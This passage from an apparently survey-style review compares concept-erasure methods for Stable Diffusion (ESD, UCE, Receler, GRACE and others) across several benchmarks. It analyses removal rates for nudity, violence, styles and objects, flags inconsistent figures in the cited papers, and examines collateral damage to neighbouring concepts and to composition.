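| Unedited | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 30.85 | 68.58 |
| ESD-u | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 30.57 | 68.91 |
| UCE | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 28.22 | 110.35 |
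| Receler | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 30.85 | 68.58 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 30.47 | 68.99 |

UCE and Receler again removed the most. ESD-u did much better on violence than on nudity, with about half as many violent pictures on the two harder sets. In most other papers, nudity is easier to remove than violence, so ESD-u's nudity result looks unusually poor.

A further experiment suggests that the choice of training prompts matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues retrained ESD with visual synonyms as part of the concept to erase. On nudity test prompts that also used visual synonyms, its unsafe-output rate fell from 0.80 to 0.00. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 30.58 to 29.56, and FID rose from 69.41 to 70.45. They consider the gain not worth these losses and argue that their own defence, AEGIS, gets a similar result with smaller ones. But AEGIS has a CLIP score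 of 30.21, only 0.65 points higher than the retrained ESD, and it also used visual synonyms to select the attention heads to suppress. Someone who knows what kind of prompt to expect can apparently make ESD much more effective. The experiment doesn't show how the retrained model handles other kinds of prompts.

Another test measured whether the edits spoil harmless scenes that resemble the target, such as a chef chopping tomatoes or a mannequin in beige underwear. On the scenes that resemble nudity, Receler's CLIP score fell from 33.12 to 31.36, while ESD-u, UCE, Forget-Me-Not and Diff-QuickFix scored the same as the unedited model or slightly higher. On the scenes that resemble violence, UCE and Receler both lost about 1.4 points. These figures are very weak evidence because the test used only five prompts for each concept.

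### Numbers that look wrong

Several of the quality scores in *AEGIS* are hard to believe. Receler's CLIP score and FID after the violence edit match the unedited model's to two decimal places. An edit that cuts violence by three quarters on some prompts should change at least a few of the 1,000 everyday pictures. These scores probably came from the wrong row or from a model in which the eraser was inactive. Receler's scores after the nudity edit, which are slightly worse than the unedited model's, are more plausible.

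UCE's FID of 110.35 conflicts with nearly all other results for the method. In the UCE paper, removing up to 100 artists raised FID by at most about one point, and Saha and colleagues found an even smaller rise after removing nudity. UCE also has identical CLIP and FID scores in both tables above. Huang and colleagues may have removed nudity and violence in one edit, or copied the scores from one table to the other.

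UCE may really have damaged the model. Its CLIP score fell by 2.6 points, more than any other method's in the two tables, and earlier tests with celebrities showed that a badly balanced UCE edit can wreck a model. If that happened here, UCE's low unsafe-output rates would be less impressive, because a detector finds less nudity in broken pictures. Forget-Me-Not's FID is even stranger. It rose by 45 points, although the method's 35 training steps barely changed the amount of nudity and slightly raised the CLIP score.

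The results of the retraining experiment contain at least one definite error. They list a violence rate of 6.74% after retraining for AdvUnlearn, another erasure method. No whole number of the 121 violence prompts gives that rate, but 6 of the 89 nudity prompts does. That rate and the two figures reported with it also appear in the nudity column for a different method. The retrained ESD also has identical quality scores for nudity and violence. The large fall in ESD's unsafe-output rate is probably sound, but the exact loss of image quality is uncertain.

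### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests seven methods, including ESD, UCE and Receler, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and does not propose a method of its own. The benchmark, called HUB, covers 33 target concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon or game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violent content and disturbing content).

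For each concept, a language model listed typical attributes, such as clothing or surroundings, and then wrote about 10,000 prompts that combine them. The prompts are therefore longer and more varied than "a photo of Pikachu". Moon and colleagues measured how many of the pictures still showed the target concept. They used existing classifiers to detect celebrities and unsafe content. For styles and characters, they used a vision-language model that compared each picture with three from the unedited model. In a check on labelled pictures, the vision-language model recognised about 83% of the styles and characters present.

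The locality test uses the 100 words from a dictionary database that CLIP places closest to each target. It prompts for "a photo of" each word ten times and counts how often the picture shows it. In the table, "target" is the share of pictures that still show the target, and "neighbours" is the share of pictures for the 100 nearby words that are correct.

| Category | Unedited: target / neighbours | ESD: target / neighbours | UCE: target / neighbours | Receler: target / neighbours |
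|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8% / 48.2% | 8.5% / 20.4% | 0.1% / 37.1% | 0.8% / 23.0% |
| Styles | 63.8% / 69.8% | 9.8% / 38.4% | 36.3% / 69.6% | 3.8% / 33.7% |
| Characters | 68.3% / 57.8% | 4.7% / 32.9% | 3.4% / 50.3% | 2.6% / 37.1% |
| Unsafe content | 64.7% / 60.9% | 34.3% / 12.4% | 60.3% / 57.1% | 27.2% / 32.7% |

UCE removed nearly all of the celebrities and characters, and spared more neighbouring concepts than ESD or Receler. These targets have distinctive names, which the prompts nearly always contain, and UCE redirects those names. It removed less than half of the styles and almost none of the unsafe content, which people can describe in many ways without using a particular word. At least for UCE, this contrast is better evidence for the "trigger-specific" account than the visual synonyms were.

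ESD and Receler removed more unsafe content, but they also made the model much worse at drawing other things. After the ESD edit, the model correctly drew only about a fifth as many of the neighbouring words as before. Some of the affected words have no obvious link to the targets. In ten attempts at each word, the unedited model drew a baby ten times and a machine eight times. The ESD model never drew either, the Receler model drew three babies and four machines, and the UCE model drew ten of each.

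The editing procedure probably made this worse. Moon and colleagues trained one model to remove all three kinds of unsafe content together, but trained a separate model for each celebrity, style or character. "Disturbing" is also a vague target, and steering away from it may affect a very wide range of pictures. The result is a reason for caution about broad edits, but it doesn't measure how much harm an edit for nudity alone would do.

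Removing a narrow concept also affected other concepts. The unedited model drew a correct banana in eight of ten pictures. After the removal of Pikachu, that number fell to two with ESD, six with UCE and one with Receler. ESD and Receler evidently removed some features that Pikachu and bananas share, such as the colour. The individual counts are rough because each word had only ten pictures, but the averages over 100 words are much more reliable.

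### Other scores in the benchmark

In another HUB test, Moon and colleagues took prompts that mention the target along with other things, such as a celebrity in front of a skyline with a hot air balloon, and checked whether those other things still appeared. Receler had the lowest average of the seven methods, 49.7%, compared with 54.8% for ESD and 57.7% for UCE. This suggests that Receler's mask, which is meant to confine the correction to the target, often fails to do so on detailed prompts.

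Receler was the hardest to bypass. When Moon and colleagues translated prompts into five other European languages, the target still appeared in 2.8% of Receler's pictures, averaged over all categories, compared with 6.9% for ESD and 11.6% for UCE. On Ring-A-Bell prompts for unsafe content, the rate fell from 79.6% to 38.9% with Receler, 47.6% with ESD and 78.0% with UCE. Receler's rate is far above the 4% that Huang and colleagues found for nudity. HUB's 38.9% covers three kinds of unsafe content, but the rate for nudity alone was still 20.6%.

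Moon and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything, and their results clearly support this. Their overall ranking, which averages each method's rank on nine scores, puts UCE first, Receler second and ESD fifth. The ranking is less useful than that conclusion because it gives editing time the same weight as removing the target, and four of the nine scores improve when the edited model stays close to the original. A method that barely changes the model can therefore rank well, and UCE's changes for unsafe content were almost that small.

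Receler's average image quality score also seems to contain a mistake. Its FID was between 13.3 and 14.5 for eight of the ten characters, but 26.27 for SpongeBob and 25.46 for Stitch. Selective Amnesia, a much more damaging method, had almost exactly the same scores for those two characters. Scoring pictures from the wrong model would explain this. Without those two, Receler's average FID for characters would be about 13.9 instead of 16.3, close to UCE's 14.1.

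### A study of unsafe content

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind *TRCE*) compares 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE but not Receler, Forget-Me-Not or Diff-QuickFix. It uses "NSFW" ("not safe for work") to mean nudity, violence and horror.

Three people labelled each of 8,015 pictures that the unedited model had generated from four sets of prompts. How offensive a prompt was turned out to be a poor predictor of whether its picture was unsafe. All the prompts in the set from the forum 4chan are highly offensive, but only 23% of the pictures were unsafe. In the I2P set, under 2% of the prompts are highly offensive, but 41% of the pictures were unsafe. Offensive remarks often describe nothing that a model could draw, and a politely worded request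 for a painting in a certain style can produce a nude.

Chen and colleagues then gave ESD and UCE the same 14 terms to erase, from "nudity" and "blood" to "distorted face", and used the automatic classifier that agreed best with the human labels. The table gives the reduction in unsafe pictures, where a negative number means an increase.

| Prompts | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | Safe Latent Diffusion, medium |
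|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 10.1% | 6.4% | 23.3% | 60.0% |
| 4chan | −5.4% | −1.2% | 25.5% | 69.0% |
| Lexica | 10.1% | 2.1% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| Template | 14.1% | 16.3% | 36.4% | 47.3% |

Both versions of ESD, ESD-x and ESD-u, had almost no effect, and their order on I2P was the reverse of that in the ESD paper. Chen and colleagues suggest that ESD needs different settings for each concept, which may be right. In the ESD paper, however, a single edit erased a list of 20 terms and nearly halved the rate of violent pictures, so something in the new setup evidently made the edit much weaker. ESD-u also had the best FID of the 13 methods on everyday captions (17.77), as expected of a model that had hardly changed.

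ESD-u did better when the edit had a single theme. Trained only on terms for nudity, it reduced nudity in images generated from Ring-A-Bell prompts by 44%, compared with 49% for UCE and 11% for ESD-x. This supports the original advice to use ESD-u rather than ESD-x for nudity, and is another reason to think the long list was part of the problem.

Safe Latent Diffusion easily beat both methods on ordinary prompts, but on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts its medium setting cut the rate by only 3%. Chen and colleagues recommend methods that act during generation when time and computing power are limited, but not for models that anyone can download.

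### Objects, a style and editing times

The last of the four comparisons comes from *Beyond Text Prompts*, which proposes TICoE, a method that trains on both prompts and pictures. Its tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 include ESD, UCE and Forget-Me-Not. The table gives the share of pictures that still showed the target.

| Target | ESD | UCE | Forget-Me-Not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 37% | 56% | 79% |
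| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 2% | 32% |
| Church | 44% | 28% | 52% |
| Tench (a fish) | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Gun | 2% | 2% | 16% |

Forget-Me-Not came last every time, though it removed far more of the objects than of the nudity. The Van Gogh prompts all have the form "The Starry Night by Vincent van Gogh", so they test only whether his name still produces his style. The nudity prompts come from I2P and often describe something like a Greek goddess posing for a painter. As in HUB, UCE matched or beat ESD on most concepts with a clear name but did worse on nudity.

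For the gun, every method received the same set of varied prompts for the concept. The test measured how well each edited model could still draw things that look similar or appear in similar scenes, such as cameras and umbrellas. Forget-Me-Not kept 86% of them, ESD 60% and UCE 40%. In HUB, UCE had preserved more related concepts than ESD in every category. One possible reason for the reversal is that UCE redirects every prompt on its list, and a long list of scenes with guns also contains much that is unrelated to guns. The percentages are all consistent with a test of just 63 pictures, so chance could have affected them considerably.

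In the same experiment, Moon and colleagues timed each edit on one type of graphics card, an Nvidia A6000.

| Method | Minutes in *Beyond Text Prompts* | Minutes in HUB |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44 | 106 |
| UCE | 2 | 0.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3 | – |
| Receler | – | 100 |

The two times for ESD differ by more than a factor of two, and Gong and colleagues' 62 minutes lies between them. UCE's times differ by an even larger factor, probably because the edit is so short that its measured time depends mostly on what else is timed, such as loading the model. The times are still broadly consistent, with ESD and Receler taking about an hour per edit and UCE and Forget-Me-Not a few minutes at most. Diff-QuickFix takes under a second, according to its own paper. The difference hardly matters for one concept, but a company that receives a new removal request every day would notice it. Receler does save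 storage, since it needs about 10 megabytes per concept instead of 3.28 gigabytes for a whole edited model.

### Why one method's results range from 6% to 83%

Researchers report widely varying reductions in unsafe pictures with ESD. The rows below are for ESD-u, except HUB's, for which Moon and colleagues don't specify the version.

| Source | Prompts | What counts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
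| ESD paper | All of I2P | Pictures with exposed body parts | 83% |
| Gong and colleagues | I2P | Exposed body parts | 81% |
| UCE paper | I2P | Pictures with nudity | 64% |
| Moon and colleagues | Nudity prompts by a language model | Pictures flagged as inappropriate | 57% |
| ESD paper | Sexual prompts in I2P | Pictures flagged as inappropriate | 54% |
| Huang and colleagues | 300 prompts from I2P | Exposed body parts | 37% |
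| Huang and colleagues | 300 prompts from I2P | Pictures with any exposed body part | 13% |
| Chen and colleagues | All of I2P | Nudity, violence or horror | 6% |

The way of counting explains part of the range. The 37% and the 13% describe the same pictures, but the first is the drop in exposed body parts and the second is the drop in unsafe pictures. Before the edit, about 135 of the 300 pictures counted as unsafe, with an average of 2.3 exposed parts each. Afterwards, about 117 did, with an average of 1.7. ESD-u had covered people up somewhat, but a picture with a single exposed part, such as an armpit, still counted as unsafe. The two figures from the ESD paper also come from the same edited model, and they differ by almost 30 points because the prompts and detectors differ.

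The list of body parts makes little difference to these results, though bellies, feet and armpits made up nearly half of the parts that Huang and colleagues detected in the unedited model's pictures. Without those three, ESD-u's reduction would be 36% instead of 37%, Receler's would be 90% instead of 88%, and Diff-QuickFix would show a small increase instead of a small reduction.

The detector's threshold can also change the result. If an edit lowers the detector's confidence that a picture shows nudity from 0.9 to 0.55, the picture still counts as unsafe at the threshold of 0.5 used in *AEGIS*, but the edit counts as a success at the 0.6 used in *Beyond Text Prompts*. Any edit that makes nudity less explicit without removing it will look better at the higher threshold.

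The choice of prompts probably has a larger effect. Most I2P prompts don't lead to nudity, and Chen and colleagues' human labellers found it in under 16% of the pictures. Huang and colleagues kept only prompts that had produced inappropriate pictures at least half the time, and their unedited model showed nudity in 45%. An edit just strong enough to prevent nudity on borderline prompts would do well on the full set and badly on Huang and colleagues' selection.

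Differences in the recipe at least partly explain the 6%, because that edit had to remove 14 things at once. They don't explain the 13%, since Huang and colleagues list the same number of steps, learning rate and $\eta$ as the original recipe. Harder prompts and stricter counting could account for much of the gap from 83%, but probably not all of it. Other groups, including Receler's, found that ESD removed most exposed body parts, so the ESD-u model in *AEGIS* may have been a poor copy.

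Results for Diff-QuickFix show a similar discrepancy. It hardly affected nudity or everyday pictures in *AEGIS*, whereas Lee and colleagues, who developed HiRM, found clear effects on both. Either outcome could easily result from how strongly the method penalizes changes to the weights or which harmless phrase replaces the target.

For nudity, only Receler's first place is therefore consistent across the tests. It removed more than ESD and UCE in its own paper, in *AEGIS* and in HUB, which each counted nudity differently. ESD did better than UCE in HUB, in *Beyond Text Prompts* and in the UCE paper, but worse in *AEGIS* and in Chen and colleagues' study. Anyone choosing between those two would have to test both on the prompts they expect.

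### Why FID scores from different tests can't be compared

Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 68.58 in *AEGIS*, which uses 1,000 captions, and 14.50 in the ESD paper, which uses 30,000.

FID uses feature vectors of 2,048 numbers each. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 pictures has a rank of at most 999, so the sample shows no variation in more than half of the possible directions. This missing variation counts as a difference between the two sets, so even two samples of 1,000 photographs from the same collection would score well above zero. With 30,000 pictures the error is much smaller.

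Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct this error, because its size depends on how varied the pictures are. Using the same number of captions doesn't make scores comparable either. With about 10,000 captions, ESD scored 17.77 in Chen and colleagues' study and 31.02 in *Beyond Text Prompts*, perhaps because the image sizes or reference photographs differed. Some papers measure FID against the original model's output instead of real photographs, which gives much lower numbers, such as UCE's 1.82.

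In *AEGIS*, the nudity edits added 0.8 points to the unedited model's score for ESD-u, 1.5 each for Diff-QuickFix and Receler, and 41.8 for UCE. Differences of about a point mean little with 1,000 captions, and a few of the defences in that test scored better than the unedited model. In HUB, which used 30,000 captions, the edits for unsafe content added 0.8 points for UCE, 2.5 for ESD and 2.7 for Receler. The smaller sample explains why all the scores in *AEGIS* are high, but not why UCE's is so much higher than the rest.

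## What the edited models lose besides the target concept

An edit can damage particular abilities while leaving FID and CLIP score on COCO captions almost unchanged. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD raised FID only from 17.87 to 17.96, but lowered the model's score by 27% on a test of whether each object has the colour given in the prompt.

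This sort of damage has little effect on average scores. Suppose an edit ruins the images for 1% of the captions, lowering their CLIP score from 31 to 20. The overall average falls by only 0.11, which most readers would take for no change. For many targets the affected share is probably even smaller, because everyday captions seldom mention concepts closely related to the target.

FID and the CLIP score can also miss properties given to the wrong object. If a model swaps the colours of a car and a dog, FID may hardly change because it doesn't use the prompts. The CLIP score can miss the swap because it depends mostly on which objects appear and much less on which property belongs to which object.

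Researchers have therefore looked separately for damage to neighbouring concepts, to composition (combining objects and properties as the prompt asks) and to overall quality.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun et al., 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. For each target, a language model generated a list of related concepts that an edit might harm. Some look similar (cat and tiger), some are artists with similar styles (Monet and Pissarro), and some form familiar pairs (sun and moon). A fourth group, "subset-superset", mostly pairs members of the same class, such as goldfish and guppy.

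Amara and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods. For each concept, they used at least ten prompts and generated ten images per prompt, then used CLIP as a classifier to check whether each image showed what its prompt described. AdvUnlearn, like Receler, trains the model to resist prompts that have been optimized to bring back the erased concept.

| Model | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
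|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

UCE spared the most neighbours, as it did in HUB. For objects, this is partly because it removed the least. For artists, UCE and MACE removed about the same amount, but MACE did more harm to similar artists. Receler removed the most and did the most damage in three of the four groups. In the goldfish-and-guppy group, it reduced recognition of the neighbours from 92.1% to 36.7%.

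An edit can remove too much or too little. After Receler erased "cat", the classifier recognised only 27% of pictures meant to show tigers, down from 100%. After AdvUnlearn erased it, the classifier still recognised 99% of the tigers, but also 87% of the kittens, which should have been removed along with cats.

Pictures of a neighbouring concept can remain recognisable and still look worse. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to score visible distortions, with higher scores meaning fewer distortions. Removing "cat" lowered the score from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. For the other targets (goat, lock and goldfish), UCE scored best of the three methods but still lost 6 to 10 points on each. Eleven people who each compared 50 pairs of pictures also preferred the original model's quality to UCE's.

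Unrelated concepts seemed unaffected, as all five methods kept recognition of houses and hot air balloons at 100% in the detailed results for "cat", "goat" and "seal". But these are easy subjects, and a model can get worse at drawing a house before a classifier fails to recognise it. Amara and colleagues also left out concepts that the original models struggled to draw, which other work suggests are the most easily damaged.

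### Why neighbours suffer

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) took 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups, such as dogs and musical instruments, erased them one at a time and tested all the others with 500 pictures each. The damage mostly stayed within the erased concept's group. The exceptions were "bell cote" (a small bell tower) and "oboe", which got worse whatever was erased, even Taylor Swift or nudity. The unedited model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most others.

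Similar concepts have similar prompt vectors, which may explain part of the local damage. For UCE, the damage follows from the formula, which also moves unlisted vectors that overlap with the target. But similarity can't explain all of it, because similarity is the same in both directions, and Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept could harm a second much more than erasing the second harmed the first. The weakly learned concepts also suffered, even though they weren't similar to the targets. Shared weights would explain that, since a small disturbance matters more to a concept the model can barely draw. None of these studies tested this directly.

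Bui and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed one possible cause at a time. They kept the target fixed and varied only the anchor:

- A synonym caused the least damage to other concepts but also failed to erase the target.
- A close relative, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer, erased the target and preserved the other concepts best.
- An unrelated concept did about as much damage as the empty prompt.

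This is good evidence that the choice of anchor affects the damage. A plausible reason is that moving a spaniel to another spaniel requires a smaller change than moving it to nothing. But the anchors differ in direction as well as distance, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the size of the change.

Upman et al. varied the direction being removed with CARE. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes the whole target direction from the cross-attention values, including anything the target shares with other concepts. CARE uses the same operation but reduces the shared part of that direction. With Snoopy erased, the FID of Mickey Mouse pictures, measured against the original model's, was 4.43 for CARE and 5.72 for AdaVD. CARE also erased Snoopy slightly more fully, so the improvement didn't come from a weaker edit.

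This supports the idea that overlap between concepts causes some of the damage. But pictures of a legislator also improved, from 6.07 to 5.32, even though a legislator has little in common with a cartoon dog. Upman et al. took the AdaVD figures from an earlier evaluation, so small differences in the setup may account for part of the gain.

EraseBench provides a more direct sign of overlap. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals to the list of concepts to keep, those animals looked better, but cats gradually came back. Adding houses, elephants and boats to the list did not protect the similar animals. These results come from sample pictures. They are consistent with the idea that cats and tigers share features that an edit cannot remove from one and fully keep in the other.

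### Subclasses and shared attributes

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how edits follow the hierarchy of concepts. Their dataset, SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), sorts 79 kinds of object from COCO into 11 superclasses, such as vehicles, food and furniture. Each object has 64 prompts, such as "car", "red car" and "small red wooden car", that combine up to three attributes: size, colour and material. This gives 5,056 prompts, with four pictures for each.

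The paper tested UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and SPM, which adds very small adapters to the model. It used CLIP and three vision-language models to check the pictures. The results for ESD and AdvUnlearn are less safe to rely on than those for the other four, because these two methods appear only in the main tests on version 1.4 and the paper's stated limitations include leaving out fine-tuning methods.

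Erasing a superclass hardly affected its members. After UCE erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced vehicles in 94.2% of pictures, down from 95.7%. In seven of the eleven superclasses, the rate stayed above 80% with all six methods. The lowest rates, between 57% and 66%, were for kitchen and indoor objects.

This is incomplete erasure rather than collateral damage, and it shows that an edit to a general word may do little. "Vehicle" and "car" probably have rather different prompt vectors, and a prompt for a car doesn't need the word "vehicle". Saha and colleagues removed an object more fully by erasing its 63 variants one after another than by erasing them all at once. Their plots show only how often the target remained, so we don't know how so many edits affected the rest of the model.

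Erasing a specific object damaged related ones much more. Removing "cup" with UCE, RECE, MACE or SPM reduced recognition of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. In sample pictures, erasing "blue couch" also prevented the models from drawing a blue chair. Saha and colleagues found greater damage to concepts closer to the target, whether they measured closeness by CLIP similarity or by the number of differing attributes. This correlation fits the explanation from shared prompt vectors but doesn't establish it.

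The average damage in SEE is surprisingly large. Across all the concepts that should have survived, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other methods. SEE uses COCO objects, so losses this large should also lower scores on COCO captions, but UCE's CLIP score there typically falls by only a few tenths of a point. UCE also left the other Imagenette classes intact in its own paper. Prompts with several attributes may be more fragile than ordinary captions, but the discrepancy is large enough that SEE's averages need confirmation. Its comparison between near and distant concepts is probably more reliable.

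Saha and colleagues also tested whether an erased object's attributes move to other objects in the picture. They erased a target such as "bench" and used prompts like "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". The other object (here, the bird) took on the target's attribute (wooden) in 35% of the unedited model's pictures. The rate rose to 52% with UCE and to between 57% and 61% with the other methods.

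Colour had the lowest leakage rate before the edits, at 20%, but that rate more than doubled with each of the four methods that have a reported breakdown. Size had the highest rate both before and after the edits, though it is hard to judge whether a donut is "large" when no couch appears beside it.

The attention maps suggest how this happens. In the unedited model, "wooden" receives attention at the bench. After the edit, it receives attention at the bird, and the model draws a wooden bird. The word is still in the prompt, so it has to affect some other part of the image. This fits the way cross-attention works, but an attention map doesn't prove the cause. Attributes might shift to another object whenever their own object is missing, even in an unedited model. Comparing the edited models' pictures with pictures in which the original model happened to omit the bench would separate the two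 explanations.

### Counting, colours and positions

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested composition more broadly. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods, one of them in two versions, and tested the edited models on two existing benchmarks, with no prompts that mention nudity. T2I-CompBench++ scores how well pictures follow instructions about colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers. GenEval checks for specified objects and their properties.

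The table shows results for the four tested methods that this reference explains in detail. The scores for colours, positions and counting come from T2I-CompBench++, and the score for drawing both of two objects comes from GenEval. "Nudity removed" was measured on 200 prompts from I2P.

| Model | Nudity removed | Colours | Positions | Counting | Both objects drawn | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
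| Original | – | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.351 | 17.87 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.260 | 0.086 | 0.405 | 0.240 | 17.96 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.351 | 0.092 | 0.430 | 0.268 | 18.24 |
| Receler | 95.0% | 0.289 | 0.090 | 0.433 | 0.258 | 18.18 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32.0% | 0.302 | 0.113 | 0.441 | 0.273 | 17.71 |

All four edits made the model more likely to leave out one of two requested objects, but FID did not reflect this. Forget-Me-Not had a better FID than the original model. ESD did the most harm in every column except FID.

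Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Nearly all the milder edits improved the T2I-CompBench++ score for shapes, by up to 18.5%, and there is no obvious reason why removing nudity would do that. The average over the other categories falls by 1% for UCE, 5% for Forget-Me-Not, 9% for Receler and 13% for ESD.

GenEval's results for positions are weaker still. The unedited model scored only 0.033, and the reported changes are all consistent with a baseline of 13 correct pictures. If that is the baseline, UCE's reported 38.5% loss is a drop from 13 correct pictures to eight.

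A method can remove nudity thoroughly without doing much damage to composition, at least by the measures Komaei Koma and colleagues used. ACE removed 99.5% of nudity with no drop in its average score on either benchmark, while Forget-Me-Not removed only 32% and still lost some composition. ESD, UCE and Receler removed almost the same amount of nudity but did quite different amounts of damage. The paper describes a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and preserving composition, but this description fits the most destructive methods better than the others.

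The study attributes the damage to concepts sharing the same cross-attention features, so that changing the weights for one disturbs the others. This is plausible for ESD, but changed weights can't be the only cause. Receler leaves all the original weights alone, and SAFREE, which intervenes only during generation, still lost 7.8% on T2I-CompBench++. Evidently an added module or a changed prompt can disturb composition too. The study compares finished methods that differ in many ways, so its results can't show which difference matters.

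### Loss of overall quality

Some edits damage nearly everything the model draws. EraseDiff and Scissorhands, two other methods in the same study, removed 100% of the nudity but raised FID to 73.11 and 49.49. On GenEval's simplest task, drawing one named object, the original model succeeded 92.5% of the time and these two about 5%. Scissorhands often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. Those images count as successful removals because they contain no nudity, so a perfect removal score is weak evidence of a good edit unless the model can still draw what people ask for.

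The damage to AdvUnlearn is harder to notice. It also removed all the nudity, its FID was only 18.48, and it could still draw single objects, but its average score on T2I-CompBench++ fell by 37%. On I2P prompts rewritten to omit the nudity, such as "a man" instead of "a naked man", a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt fell from 0.273 to 0.097. It fell only to 0.248 for ESD and 0.268 for UCE.

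Edit strength is the best-supported cause of a general decline. ESD lost much of its object accuracy when only $\eta$ was raised, which establishes strength as the cause for that method. UCE's collapse beyond 100 erased artists is weaker evidence, because the preservation set shrank at the same time. For EraseDiff and Scissorhands, excessive strength is a reasonable guess, but Komaei Koma and colleagues did not compare weaker and stronger versions.

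### Methods that protect neighbours

One response to these findings is to choose a better anchor. Bui and colleagues' method, AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), searches for one during training. It favours a concept that the edit strongly disturbs but that is not a synonym of the target, usually one closely related to it. *SELECT* (2025) likewise concludes that no fixed anchor suits every target, and adds explicit protection for sibling concepts.

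Another way to protect similar concepts is to confine the edit to one region of the picture. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't determine which of them survive. Receler's results on EraseBench support this point, since its mask did little to preserve tigers.

*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind RECE) also restricts the directions and timing of the change. It first runs prompts about the target through the original model and finds the main directions in which the U-Net's features vary, giving more weight to prompts closer to the target's name. It then trains small adapters in the U-Net while the original weights stay frozen.

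The adapters need a goal that leaves the rest of the prompt intact. If $e_c$ is CLIP's vector for the whole prompt and $e_s$ its vector for the target, both with length one, GRACE calculates a "safe anchor" by removing the target's part:

$$e_{\text{safe}}\propto e_c-(e_c^{\top}e_s)\,e_s.$$

Training makes the predicted picture resemble this anchor and penalises changes outside the target's directions:

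$$\mathcal{L}=1-v^{\top}e_{\text{safe}}+\frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\lVert\Delta h_l^{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta h_l\rVert}.$$

Here $v$ is CLIP's vector for the predicted picture, $\Delta h_l$ is the adapter's change in layer $l$, and $\Delta h_l^{\perp}$ is the part of that change outside the target's directions. During generation, a gate measures how much of each layer's features lies in those directions and strengthens or weakens the adapter accordingly, so the adapter should barely change a picture without the target.

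Gong and colleagues erased cartoon characters from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the edited models' pictures of other characters with the original model's. The table also gives the CLIP score for Snoopy, where a lower score means more complete removal.

| Method | Snoopy, CLIP score | Hello Kitty, FID | Pikachu, FID | Pikachu, FID after erasing three characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 25.44 | 33.14 | 26.52 | 45.42 |
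| MACE | 23.50 | 86.81 | 91.78 | 120.84 |
| SPM | 19.38 | 21.99 | 32.37 | 44.32 |
| SPEED | 20.90 | 25.71 | 21.43 | 29.67 |
| GRACE | 20.07 | 21.07 | 19.74 | 23.68 |

GRACE preserved the other characters best. Its lead over the next best method was small when only Snoopy was erased, but grew with three targets. It also did less harm to broader classes. After Snoopy was erased, its pictures of ordinary dogs had an FID of 24.50, compared with 28.50 for SPEED and 35.20 for ESD.

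The most useful evidence comes from removing parts of the method. With nudity as the target, FID on preserved concepts was 19.27 for the full version, 27.50 without the gate, and 28.30 without the penalty on other directions. All three versions reduced the nudity rate to 0%, so where and when the method applies a correction affects the damage even when the measured removal is the same. Starting the correction earlier removed the target more fully but did more harm to neighbouring concepts and overall quality.

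The developers ran these tests themselves and tuned $\lambda$ and the starting time for each concept. The tests don't include UCE or Receler, and the main experiments don't cover counting, positions or attribute binding. Protection also weakened as the list of erased concepts grew. After GRACE erased 50 celebrities, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 26.73 to 22.86, though SPEED's fell further, to 19.34. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone with the files can remove its adapters, as they can Receler's eraser.

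## Tests of whether the concept is gone or only separated from its name

The ESD paper presents erasure as a change to the weights that nobody can get around, even if they have the weights. Many later researchers think such edits mostly stop a model from drawing a concept when the prompt names it. *VisualErase* (2026) says many existing methods redirect what a model draws for text related to the target, and *Beyond Text Prompts* objects that some methods remain tied to the prompts used for the edit.

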